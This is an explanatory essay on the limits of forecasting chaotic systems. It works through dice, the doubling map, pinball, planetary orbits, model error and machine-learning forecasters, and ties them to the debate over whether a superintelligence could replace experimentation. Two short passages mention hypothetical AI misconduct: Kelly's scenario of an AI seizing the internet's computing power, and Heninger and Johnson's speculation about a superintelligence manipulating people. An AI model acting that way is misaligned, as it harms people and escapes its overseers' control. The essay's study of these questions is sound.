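# Limits of prediction in chaotic systems and whether intelligence can replace experimentation

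## What do chaos and experiments have to do with the limits of intelligence?

A chaotic system follows fixed laws and stays within bounds, but states that start close together typically separate exponentially fast. The weather is the usual example. Nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, and the small errors in any measurement grow until the forecast is worthless. A better forecaster can predict somewhat further ahead, but not indefinitely. Someone who wants to know whether a new drug damages the liver faces a different obstacle. The facts that would settle the question may be missing from everything people have written down so far, in which case somebody has to run a test. Both obstacles bear on a dispute about how much an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human could foresee, and how much it could work out without trial and error.

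### What Laplace's intellect would need

The dispute goes back to 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of every object at a single instant, and can analyse all of it. For this being "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

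This confidence came from astronomy. People had once taken comets for signs of divine anger. Then Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted its next return. Alexis Clairaut calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would alter its path, and it came back in 1759. Laplace held that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and that human ignorance is the only difference between them. But he wrote that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had described, and the rest of his essay is about probability, the tool for reasoning without full knowledge. For this reason the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), calls the demon a straw man that Laplace set up in order to say what people must do instead.

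Laplace's demon is still a useful straw man, because we can list what it would need. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) credit it with three powers in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. It observes the exact state of the system, knows the true laws by which that state changes, and can calculate the state at any later time, arbitrarily fast.

The state of a system is the full list of quantities that, with the laws, fixes what the system does next, and the initial condition is the state from which a forecast starts. A model is a set of equations, or a program, that stands in for the real thing. Its parameters are the numbers that set the strength of each effect in it, such as the springiness of a table top. A model is deterministic if a given state always leads to the same later history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) traces much of the confusion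 about chaos to people who equate determinism with predictability. Chaotic models are fully deterministic, and a forecaster who lacks the exact state still cannot say for long what they will do. (Whether the universe itself is deterministic is a further question, which quantum mechanics complicates.)

Take away one of the demon's powers at a time and three kinds of ignorance appear:

- Ignorance of the present state. The forecaster knows the rules but has measured the starting point only roughly. Chaos does its damage here, because it magnifies the error.
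- Ignorance of the laws or parameters. The forecaster has the wrong equations, or the right ones with wrong numbers in them. Observations and experiments can supply what is missing.
- Ignorance of the consequences of what one already knows. All the information is there, and nobody has done the working. Thought and computer simulation help with this.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré drew nearly the same division in *Science and Hypothesis* and ranked the three kinds of ignorance by depth. In the shallowest, a person does not know whether the fifth decimal of some logarithm is a 9. The chance is one in ten, but the person could calculate the answer. In the second, we know the laws that the minor planets obey but not their original arrangement, and probability still gives sound averages. In the deepest, the laws themselves are unknown, and Poincaré thought that in general one could not even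 state a probability.

### A thrown die

All three kinds occur in a throw of a die. The die's state at release consists of its position, orientation, speed, direction and spin. No one can repeat these exactly, and each bounce enlarges the difference between one throw and the next. Poincaré (1908), in *Chance*, calculated this growth for colliding gas molecules: if one collision multiplies a small deviation by a factor *A*, then *n* collisions multiply it by *A* to the power *n*. With a factor of ten, six collisions turn a deviation of a millionth into a deviation of about one. A throw is sensitive to its initial condition, which makes it hard to predict in the same way as a chaotic system. It is not strictly chaotic, because the die soon comes to rest, while a chaotic system keeps moving and magnifying errors.

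Suppose someone has tampered with the die. *Energy Dissipation Modulates Sensitivity to Corner Advantage in Weighted Dice* (2026) describes throws of dice whose corners were filled in various combinations, which shifted their weight. In the pooled throws, the frequencies of the six faces differed slightly from one in six, and fair dice would show a difference at least that large about 4% of the time. A player who assumes the die is ordinary has a wrong parameter, and reasoning from that assumption won't correct it. The player has to test the die by weighing it, floating it in water, or throwing it many times and counting the results.

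Missing measurements can matter a good deal even when predicting how an unloaded wooden block will land. *Cuboidal Dice and Gibbs Distributions* (2013) reports experiments with a block of 13 by 20 by 23 millimetres. The experimenters tossed it 2,700 times from a leather cup onto a wooden table, and dropped it 1,000 times from a height of one metre onto polished steel. How often each face came up depended on the way of throwing, the height, the shape of the edges and the elasticity of the surface. The proposed explanation is that a long drop causes many bounces, which set the block rolling about its longest axis, so it hardly ever stops on one of its two smallest faces. The experimenters say the dependence became clear when they started tossing, although the explanation sounds obvious in hindsight.

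Finally, a player might know the launch, the distribution of weight and the properties of the table. These facts imply the result, but someone still has to work out every bounce. A simulation does this by computing what a model implies. The 2026 researchers simulated 23 classes of dice with filled corners, loaded in the same way as the physical dice. Using rigid-body mechanics alone, they reproduced the main patterns, though the result for one arrangement of the weights deviated from the real throws. They could do this because they knew where the weights were. If a programmer doesn't know that a corner is filled and simulates a fair die, a faster computer won't reveal the filled corner.

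A simulation can also have errors that are found only by comparing it with real results. *Predicting Non-Square 2D Dice Probabilities* (2014) compares real throws of long blocks with two sets of simulations, both set up to match the experiment as closely as possible. The three-dimensional simulations agreed well with the throws, but the two-dimensional ones fell outside the experimental error bars in two cases out of five, perhaps because of how the software held the blocks to a plane.

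"Experiment" here means a deliberate intervention to see what follows, while observation means recording what happens anyway. A gambler who watches a stranger's die all evening is observing it, and one who takes it home and drops it from different heights is experimenting on it. The distinction matters later because observation alone can teach us a lot. Astronomers, for example, learned the laws of Jupiter's orbit without ever running an experiment on it.

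### Details, averages and control

The average of many outcomes can be predictable even when each outcome is not. Poincaré gives the example of a life insurance company, whose manager doesn't know when any particular customer will die but still pays dividends every year. He also explained why sensitivity to small changes can make averages easier to predict. In his version of roulette, a player spins a needle over a dial with a hundred sections, alternately red and black. Changing the push by one part in a thousand or two thousand is enough to move the needle from a black section to the neighbouring red one, so nobody can predict the colour. But if the probabilities vary smoothly with the strength of the push, a push that leads to red is about as likely as the slightly stronger one that leads to the next black. Over all the sections, red and black are therefore equally likely, and we can state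 these odds without knowing anything else about how the player pushes.

This way out depends on having the laws right, and Frigg and colleagues show how badly it can fail otherwise. They give the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited computing power. The Senior Apprentice knows the true laws but measures the state imprecisely. The Freshman Apprentice measures it imprecisely too, and also has a slightly wrong model. Their task is to forecast the number of fish in a pond, as a fraction *r* of the most that the pond can hold. The Freshman computes each week's value from the last with a simple chaotic rule:

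*r*(next week) = 4 × *r* × (1 − *r*)

The true rule has a slightly different form, and the two rules' one-week predictions never differ by more than about 0.005. Frigg and colleagues started 1,024 copies of the population from slightly different values and ran them forward under both rules. The forecasts overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but barely overlapped after eight. By then the Senior could no longer predict a single value but still gave sensible probabilities, while the Freshman gave high probability to things that did not happen and almost none to what did. These figures come from one starting point in a toy model. Frigg and colleagues argue that the problem is general among nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to their causes. If so, a small error in the laws can be worse than a small error in the state, because a forecaster can express doubt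 about the state as a spread of starting points but has no equally simple way to express doubt about the form of the equations.

A process can also be controlled without being predictable far ahead. Another of Poincaré's examples is a cone balanced on its point, which will certainly fall, though the slightest tremor or breath of air decides to which side. A broomstick balanced on a palm is just as unstable, but a person can keep it upright by watching it and moving the hand, without any idea where it would be leaning a minute later. Engineers call this repeated measurement and correction while a process runs feedback. Each correction relies on a forecast of only a fraction of a second, so errors have too little time to grow. Another option is to avoid the unstable process altogether, for example by setting a die down with the six on top instead of rolling it, if the rules of the game allow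 that.

### How the two questions met in arguments about AI

Scientists knew about sensitivity to initial conditions long before they had a name for chaos. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell discussed it in the 1870s. In 1908 Poincaré applied it to the weather, writing that a difference of a tenth of a degree at some point could determine which district a cyclone hits. He also took up Laplace's theme, remarking that against an infinitely powerful and well-informed mind "we could play no game of chance", because we would always lose. But even if people knew every law, they would know the initial condition only approximately, and that is sometimes not enough to predict what will happen.

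These remarks grew into a field of research only after the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid, in 1963. The model consists of three short equations with no randomness. Its solutions never settle into a repeating pattern, and small differences at the start lead to large ones later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "chaos" caught on after a 1975 mathematical paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke.

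The question of whether intelligence can replace experiments entered the discussion of AI separately, in May 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, published the story *That Alien Message*. In it, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, at one bit per second, and a human civilisation somewhat brighter than ours spends decades using a few such transmissions to work out the physics of the universe that sent them. Yudkowsky argues that people extract far less information from what they see than it contains, so a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could infer a great deal from very little, perhaps even the idea of general relativity from a few video frames of a falling apple. He grants that there is a limit, since a single bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities,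 weighted by their probability, but he argues that this limit is far above anything humans have achieved.

Four months later Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, took an opposing view in an essay in The Technium. *Thinkism* (2008) criticizes a scenario in which an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, solves the design of artificial proteins within hours and has working nanotechnology within days. "Thinkism" is Kelly's word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. Kelly argues that many of them need experiments, and that experiments on living things take time that no amount of thought can shorten.

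Kelly's argument does not depend on chaos. Even if no system were chaotic, people might still need experiments to find out how cells age. The argument from chaos came in 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began investigating it with an essay responding to Laplace, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In it, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with any amount of computing power and memory, limited only by the laws of physics. They claim that even this mind could not do some tasks very well, because tiny uncertainties, down to those of quantum mechanics, grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Better measurement would extend the forecast only a little. They allow that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding those statistics. The exceptions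 they give are systems whose statistics change unpredictably or depend on the system's starting state.

Heninger and Johnson apply the claim to the human brain. They suggest that if chaos makes some human behavior inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate a person precisely and for long. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others, and they say the question of how much this affects the brain as a whole is partly unsolved.

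## How does a tiny measurement error limit a forecast?

Heninger and Johnson's claim that better measurement extends a forecast only a little follows from a short calculation. Suppose a forecaster has the right equations and unlimited computing power, and lacks only an exact starting point. The state error, meaning the error in what the forecaster believes the initial condition to be, has some small size *δ*₀. In a chaotic system this error grows by the same factor, on average, in every equal stretch of time. After a time *t* it has become

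*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀ × e^(*λt*)

Here e is about 2.718 and *λ* (lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, *Δ*. Setting *δ*(*t*) equal to *Δ* and solving for the time gives

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

How much error is tolerable depends on the use. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives the hypothetical example of farmers who need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time. If accuracy drops below that after ten days, spending money on monthly forecasts for them makes no sense. When *Δ* is as large as the typical difference between two states picked at random from the system's history, *T* is the forecast horizon, after which a forecast of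 the details is no better than a guess from long-run statistics.

Because *T* depends on the logarithm of the initial error, each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state adds the same amount to *T*, ln(10)/*λ* or about 2.3/*λ*. To double *T*, a forecaster whose initial error is a millionth of *Δ* must reduce it to a millionth of a millionth of *Δ*.

Researchers can find *λ* by running the same model twice. They can use the method in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026), which is to let the model run until its statistics settle, copy the state, shift the copy by between a billionth and a thousandth, and run both. On a graph of the logarithm of the gap between the two runs against time, the early part is roughly a straight line with slope *λ*. For Lorenz's convection model, *λ* is about 0.9 per unit of the model's time. An error grows by a factor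 of e in one Lyapunov time, 1/*λ*, which is about 1.1 units for this model. An error of 0.001 takes about 10 units to grow to 10, which is enough to ruin the forecast, and an error a thousand times smaller takes about 18.

The formula is approximate because its exponent is an average, and errors grow faster in some of a system's states than in others. Growth also slows once the error is no longer small. The formula also holds only if tiny errors grow at the same rate as larger ones. In a fluid with eddies of all sizes, the smallest errors may grow much faster. If they do, the forecast horizon stays finite no matter how small the initial error is.

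### The doubling map

The doubling map is a chaotic system simple enough to follow by hand. Each step doubles a number *x* between 0 and 1 and drops the integer part. The gap between two nearby numbers doubles at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent *λ* is ln(2), about 0.69 per step.

It is easiest to see what happens to the forecaster's knowledge in binary, where the first digit after the point counts halves, the next counts quarters, and so on. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, just as multiplying by ten does in ordinary decimals. The map then deletes the digit that has crossed the point:

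0.1011001… → 0.011001… → 0.11001… → 0.1001…

The first binary digit shows whether *x* lies in the upper or lower half of the range. Someone who has measured 20 binary digits, a precision of about one part in a million, can name the correct half up to the nineteenth doubling. After the twentieth, the answer depends on a digit that nobody measured. Each doubling uses up one binary digit, so measuring *x* ten times more precisely, which adds about 3.3 binary digits, extends the forecast by about 3.3 doublings.

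Measurement limits the forecast, not calculation. Anyone who knows that *x* starts at exactly 1/5 can forecast it forever, because it moves through 2/5, 4/5 and 3/5 and then returns to 1/5. But no measurement can distinguish 1/5 from the numbers very close to it, and nearly all of those produce sequences that never repeat. Faster computers don't help either. Most programs store a number with 53 binary digits, and each doubling removes one, so after about 53 doublings the program returns only zero. The forecaster can still predict how *x* behaves on average. For almost every starting point, the binary digits have the same statistics as a series of coin tosses, so in the long run *x* spends half its time in each half of the range.

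### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to a pinball table. Heninger considers only the three round disks near the top, which form a triangle. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball bounces without losing speed. Two balls move towards a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d*b* apart.

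1. A ball whose path would miss the disk's centre by a distance *b* strikes the surface at an angle *θ* from head-on, where *b* = *R* sin *θ*. The angles at which the two balls strike therefore differ by d*θ* = d*b*/(*R* cos *θ*).
2. A ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so the outgoing paths differ in direction by twice as much, 2d*θ*.
3. The balls travel at least a distance *L* before they reach another disk. By then the gap between them is at least 2*L* × d*θ*, which equals (2*L*/*R*) × d*b*/cos *θ*.
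4. Since cos *θ* is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5.

After 12 bounces the gap has grown at least 5¹² times, or about 244 million times. If it began at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it is now at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of the next disk, the other misses it.

Ten times more precision at launch extends the forecast by ln(10)/ln(5), or about 1.4 bounces. The table applies this to a range of errors. The last row is the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect present theories of space and gravity to break down.

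| Error at launch | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | about 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | about 6 |
| The width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | about 12 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | about 22 |
| The Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m) | about 47 |

Most of Heninger's simplifications make the ball easier to predict. The disks are perfect circles, the ball's launch speed and direction are known exactly, and each bounce multiplies the error by 5, the smallest factor possible. A real table slopes and has friction, and its bumpers kick the ball. Heninger argues that if nobody can predict the simple game, nobody can predict the real one. This is right for a long series of bounces, but a real ball usually rolls away from the disks well before the twelfth bounce, and skilled players prefer to keep it where it moves more predictably.

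The weaker step is the claim that no one could place the ball more precisely than an atom's width, even in principle. Heninger bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, this trade-off matters only at far smaller scales. If the ball weighs 80 grams and moves at one metre per second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties leaves an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres at the first disk. That is ten million times smaller than an atom and would allow about 22 bounces. Rough surfaces and the thermal motion of atoms would ruin the forecast much earlier, but those are engineering problems. Heninger's number is therefore too low as a limit in principle, but the corrected number is also low because the number of predictable bounces grows only logarithmically with precision.

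Heninger explains that treating the ball with quantum mechanics from the start does not improve the forecast. The theory describes the ball by a wave packet, which gives the probability of finding it at each place. The centre of the packet follows the path given by the ordinary calculation, and its width grows at the same rate as the error in that calculation. Soon the packet covers the whole table. From then on, even a perfect calculation gives only the probability of each position, at least on the usual interpretations of quantum mechanics, in which no hidden fact determines beforehand where the ball will be found.

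### From billiard balls to black holes

In 1978 the British physicist Michael Berry made a similar calculation for billiard balls and asked how soon a bystander's gravity would matter. Popular retellings give different counts. Anecdote's *the billiard ball example* (2007), taking the story from the book *The Black Swan*, puts it at the ninth impact, while Gizmodo's *the physical limit of trick shots in billiards* gives six or seven collisions. By a rough estimate, a 70 kg person standing a metre away shifts a ball by about two billionths of a metre in one second. That shift grows to the width of a ball in about seven collisions if each one multiplies it by ten, or about five if each multiplies it by thirty. This factor depends on how far the balls travel between collisions, so the count varies from table to table.

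Saturn's moon Hyperion is large, very irregular in shape, and tumbles as it orbits. In *Nonlinear time series analysis of Hyperion's rotation*, Tarnopolski (2013) obtained a Lyapunov time of about 30 days for this tumbling, or one and a half orbits. The figure comes from simulations, because the record of the moon's brightness had only 38 observations, too few for a reliable estimate. *Influence of a second satellite on the rotational dynamics* (2016) collects other values, which go up to seven orbits, or about 150 days. In *Quantum Hyperion* (2008), a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll says the moon's orientation becomes completely unpredictable after about a month. That treats the Lyapunov time as the forecast horizon. But with a Lyapunov time of 30 days, an error of one degree in the orientation would take about four months to reach 60 degrees.

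The same moon's orbit is very predictable. According to Science News' *Blazing Hyperion on his orbed fire*, astronomers can calculate Hyperion's position in its orbit years ahead to within a fraction of a second. So how predictable Hyperion is depends on which quantity one wants to know.

Laplace drew his confidence from the planets, whose orbits are also chaotic, though very slowly. According to Laskar's history, *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012), most astronomers assumed until recently that the Solar System was stable. In 1989 Laskar published a calculation that used equations for the slow deformation of the orbits instead of the planets' positions along them. This allowed steps of 500 years, so a computer could cover 200 million years in a few hours. He found a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years, and other researchers confirmed it three years later by computing the planets' motions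 directly.

By Laskar's figures, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows tenfold every 10 million years, reaching 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the position ten times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only 10 million years. Such forecasts are ample for planning a space mission but too short to settle whether Mercury will one day hit Venus. In 1994 Laskar simulated the Solar System 500 million years ahead, along with four versions whose starting positions differed by 15 metres. He kept the version in which Mercury's orbit became most elongated and repeated the procedure from there. After 13 rounds, covering less than 3.5 billion years, Mercury's orbit was elongated enough for a collision. The equations and measurements allow this future along with many in which no collision occurs, and Laskar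 concludes that one can only compute many solutions and study their statistics.

Measurement error can hide whether a system is chaotic. *Is the outer Solar System chaotic?* compares simulations of the outer planets from different starting positions, all within the uncertainty of the observations. Some simulations are chaotic, with Lyapunov times from 11 million to 230 million years, and others are not.

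*Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length* (Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen, 2020) reports the most extreme figures, which come from simulations of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. The researchers released three equal masses from rest in 1,212 different arrangements, followed each group until one body escaped, and then ran the calculation backwards. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so a sufficiently accurate calculation must return to its starting point. With the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the runs did not. The researchers then calculated with about 300 decimal places and increased the accuracy step by step, but each tenfold improvement corrected only about one failure in fifteen.

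Among triples of million-solar-mass black holes that start about a parsec (3.3 light years) apart, this trend implies that up to 5% magnify errors so strongly that even a difference smaller than the Planck length changes the outcome. Boekholt and colleagues call these systems "fundamentally unpredictable". The figure holds for bodies released from rest and assumes that nothing in nature fixes a position more finely than the Planck length. For the other triples, a precision coarser than the Planck length would be enough in principle, but astronomers will never get close to it. The statistics, however, barely depended on precision. Very rough and very accurate computations gave maps of the triples' lifetimes that differed in detail, but a standard statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions of lifetimes.

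### When the equations are slightly wrong

In all these cases the forecaster had the right equations. Model error, an error in the laws, parameters or approximations used to compute the forecast, adds a small error at every step, and chaos magnifies each one. Suppose the true rule in the doubling map is to double *x* and add a tiny amount *ε*, but the forecaster doesn't know about the addition. After *n* steps the forecast is off by *ε* × (2ⁿ − 1), even with a perfect start. This is almost the same as the error from starting with a state error of *ε*. Even if *x* were measured to a thousand digits, the model error would limit the forecast to about (1/*λ*) × ln(*Δ*/*ε*) steps.

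This estimate fits the fish pond example from Frigg and colleagues, where the two apprentices' forecasts barely overlapped after eight weeks. Under the Freshman's rule, errors double every week on average. The rule can be wrong by at most 0.005 in one week, and an error of that size grows to fill the whole scale from 0 to 1 in 7.6 weeks.

Everyone agrees that model error destroys a detailed forecast, but Frigg and colleagues' further claim, that it can also ruin the probabilities, is disputed. The problem they describe is known as the hawkmoth effect, a name the climate researcher Erica Thompson chose by analogy with the butterfly effect. If it is common, it threatens detailed climate projections, since every climate model simplifies the equations somewhere.

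In 2016 the philosophers William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg objected that the argument relies on an analogy between a toy pond and climate science, where the questions and the evidence are different. In 2019 Winsberg examined the mathematics with Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas. Defenders of the hawkmoth effect point out that many systems lack structural stability, which means that some arbitrarily small changes to their equations alter the overall pattern of their behaviour. But this does not establish how many of the possible small changes have such an effect, how large it is, or how quickly it appears. Errors in the initial condition grow at a measurable rate, and the critics see no comparable general result for errors in the equations. Frigg and Smith replied in 2022 that the critics had misunderstood them, and that model error limits probability forecasts in principle wherever a model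 is structurally unstable.

The pond example shows that a model can be nearly right each week and still give badly wrong odds two months later. It can't show how often this happens, because its inventors chose the error, and on that point the critics have the better case. In practice, much depends on whether anyone can check the probabilities. A forecaster who issues them every day soon learns whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, but someone projecting conditions that have never occurred has no such record to check.

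### What a better forecaster can gain

A more capable forecaster can still improve the model, the estimate of the present state, and the probabilities. Recent machine-learning programs, which learn from a system's recorded behaviour without being given its equations, give a rough idea of how much these improvements help. Researchers measure the programs' forecasts in Lyapunov times to compare fast systems with slow ones.

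Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, tested Chronos, a program trained on many kinds of data but on no chaotic systems. They gave it 512 past values of a quantity and had it continue the series. Over 135 chaotic systems, its forecasts typically lasted up to about one Lyapunov time, and in one example from Lorenz's model they lasted more than three. Zhang and Gilpin call one Lyapunov time more than the expected degree of predictability. By the horizon formula, however, a perfect model that starts with an error of a thousandth of *Δ* would last about seven Lyapunov times, so one Lyapunov time is not a limit on forecasting.

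This also explains some much longer forecasting records. *Model discovery for dynamical systems with complex-valued product units* (2026) mentions earlier work that predicted Lorenz's model for more than 30 Lyapunov times. Over 30 Lyapunov times an error grows about ten trillion times, so the forecast must have started with about 13 correct digits. Simulated data can be that precise, but measurements of real systems hardly ever are. *Position* (2026), a critique of current forecasting methods, notes that horizons of several Lyapunov times, some above ten, come only from noise-free test systems. It calls a horizon close to one Lyapunov time a good result for any forecasting model, and warns that the figures depend heavily on how much error the researchers choose to tolerate.

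Better training can extend forecasts considerably within these limits. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) reports that changing how much weight a program gives to different parts of its training data extended its forecasts of Lorenz's model from about 2.3 to 4.1 Lyapunov times. Making the initial error six times smaller would give the same gain. Even random weights extended the forecasts to 3.4 Lyapunov times. The forecasts from every version eventually diverged from the system's actual behavior.

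A larger gain comes from finding the system's equations. The method in *Model discovery* searches for a short formula that fits the data. For Lorenz's model and two others, it recovered the exact equations in 84% of trials, and in 90% when it had at least 3,000 data points. Forecasts from the recovered equations never diverged from the true system if both started from exactly the same state. So for a simple system with clean data, reasoning about past observations can remove model error, leaving only state error to limit the forecast.

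Learning by imitation is much less efficient. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, beat the leading pretrained programs with a trivial method that finds the past stretch most similar to the latest one and copies what came next. Chronos, one of the pretrained programs, did better only when the record was short. A record *n* times longer makes the copied forecast's initial error about *n*^(1/*d*) times smaller, where *d* is the dimension of the system's attractor, the set of states into which it settles. (Roughly, *d* is the number of independent directions in which those states spread out.) By the horizon formula, ten times more data therefore extends the forecast by 2.3/*d* Lyapunov times. That is a little over one Lyapunov time for an attractor of dimension 2, and about a tenth for one of dimension 20.

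Training on many other systems can make up for some of the missing data. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a program called *Panda* on about 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, which they made by altering and combining the equations of 129 known ones. *Panda* then forecast about 9,300 systems that were not in its training data, more accurately than the other pretrained programs in the test. Its forecasts improved when the training data covered more kinds of system, even with the same total amount of data. It also did well on recordings of a real double pendulum, electronic circuits and crawling worms. But knowing how chaotic systems usually behave isn't enough to predict what a particular one will do under new conditions. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) describes a test of *Panda* on a model food chain that can collapse. Its forecast was accurate for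 several cycles, then drifted from the model's actual behaviour and failed to predict the collapse.

Past data can also sharpen the estimate of the present state, which is often incomplete. Chronos received only one quantity at a time, while Lorenz's model has three. Because the other variables influence the measured one, a good forecaster can infer them from its recent history. Older measurements add much less to the estimate of a quantity that is already measured. In the doubling map, an error in the previous measurement has doubled by now, an error in the one before has quadrupled, and so on. Optimally combining an endless series of equally good measurements gives an error only 13% smaller than that of the latest measurement alone, which extends the forecast by a fifth of a step. Yet Chronos's forecasts kept improving as its record grew to 17 Lyapunov times, far longer than any state stays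 relevant. Zhang and Gilpin shuffled the older parts of the record and found that they still helped. They conclude that the program had learned from the old data how the system generally behaves.

Finally, a better forecaster can give more accurate odds and know when to trust a forecast. In Zhang and Gilpin's tests, the larger versions of Chronos kept reproducing the overall shape of the attractor after their detailed forecasts had failed. In *Hierarchy of Extreme-Event Predictability in Turbulence Revealed by Machine Learning*, Yang, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a program to produce probability forecasts for a simulated turbulent fluid and examined 211 violent bursts. For most bursts, the program did better than long-run statistics only in the last one or two Lyapunov times beforehand, but for some the advantage lasted more than four. The bursts with long warning times tended to grow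 out of groups of vortices that held together for longer. Blurring the fine detail in the starting state hardly changed the warning times until it removed structures about a third as wide as the whole box. For these bursts, a forecaster would gain more by recognising a durable group of vortices than by measuring the smallest eddies.

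## How far ahead could anyone forecast the weather?

According to the horizon formula, better measurement always lengthens the forecast, though a tenfold improvement adds only a small, fixed amount. This may be too optimistic for the weather. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that in some fluids two almost identical states become as different as two randomly chosen states within a limited time, and that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". No observer could distinguish such a fluid from one that moves partly at random, even though it follows fixed laws.

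This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. The name comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Similar images are older: *Upscale and Downscale Error Growth* (Durran, Weyn and Gingrich, 2017) quotes an 1898 book review in which a grasshopper in Montana diverts a storm from Philadelphia to New York. Many people now use the phrase for any sensitivity to small changes. But Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that Lorenz's 1963 convection model doesn't show the effect he described in 1972. Forecasters can predict that model as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough, because its three equations contain no small eddies that could disturb larger ones.

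### Eddies within eddies

A low-pressure system may be a thousand kilometres across, and it contains clouds, which contain turbulent eddies. Lorenz noted in his talk that errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in single clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. A mistake about a few eddies soon spoils the forecast of a cloud, and mistakes about clouds later spoil the forecast of the whole system. The forecast horizon depends on how long errors take to spread from the eddies to the whole system.

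The forecast limit depends on how fast eddies of different sizes turn over. In a turbulent fluid, large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass energy to them at a steady rate *ε* per kilogram of fluid. If an eddy's typical speed depends only on *ε* and the eddy's size *ℓ*, it must be proportional to (*εℓ*)^(1/3) for the units to match. The turnover time is the size divided by the speed, so it is proportional to *ℓ*^(2/3). Halving an eddy's size therefore multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

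Lorenz assumed that once error has filled the eddies of one size, it takes about one turnover time to fill the eddies twice as large. Suppose that the largest eddies turn over in a time *T*, and that a forecaster has measured everything except some very small eddies. It is easiest to count backwards from the end of the climb:

1. Error takes a time *T* to spread into the largest eddies from those half their size.
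2. Before that, it takes 0.63 × *T* to reach the half-size eddies from the quarter-size ones.
3. The step before takes 0.40 × *T*, the one before that 0.25 × *T*, and so on down.

However small the eddies in which the error begins, the total never exceeds

*T* × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = *T* / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 *T*

Palmer gives an example with computers. A global weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and ignores any differences inside a box. Suppose that its forecasts are good for seven days. If errors in the newly visible eddies grow twice as fast as those in the old ones, halving the width of the boxes adds three and a half days, the next halving adds less than two, and infinitely many halvings bring the total to only 14 days. (Here each step takes half as long as the one above it, instead of 0.63 times as long.)

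The result depends on the energy spectrum, which is how much of the fluid's kinetic energy belongs to eddies of each size. Physicists often write it as *k*^(−*p*), where *k* is large for small eddies. The larger *p* is, the steeper the spectrum and the weaker the small eddies. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) gives the general rule that turnover time is proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2). Ordinary three-dimensional turbulence has *p* = 5/3, so turnover time is multiplied by 0.63 each time eddy size halves. If *p* is 3, the factor is 1, and small eddies turn over no faster than large ones. Error then takes equally long to spread from each eddy size to the next, so the total time grows without limit as the initial error is confined to smaller eddies. The table gives the time until error reaches the largest eddies, in units of their turnover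 time.

| Eddies that the error fills at the start, compared with the largest | Horizon if *p* = 5/3 | Horizon if *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 1/32 | 2.4 | 5 |
| About a thousandth | 2.68 | 10 |
| About a millionth | 2.70 | 20 |

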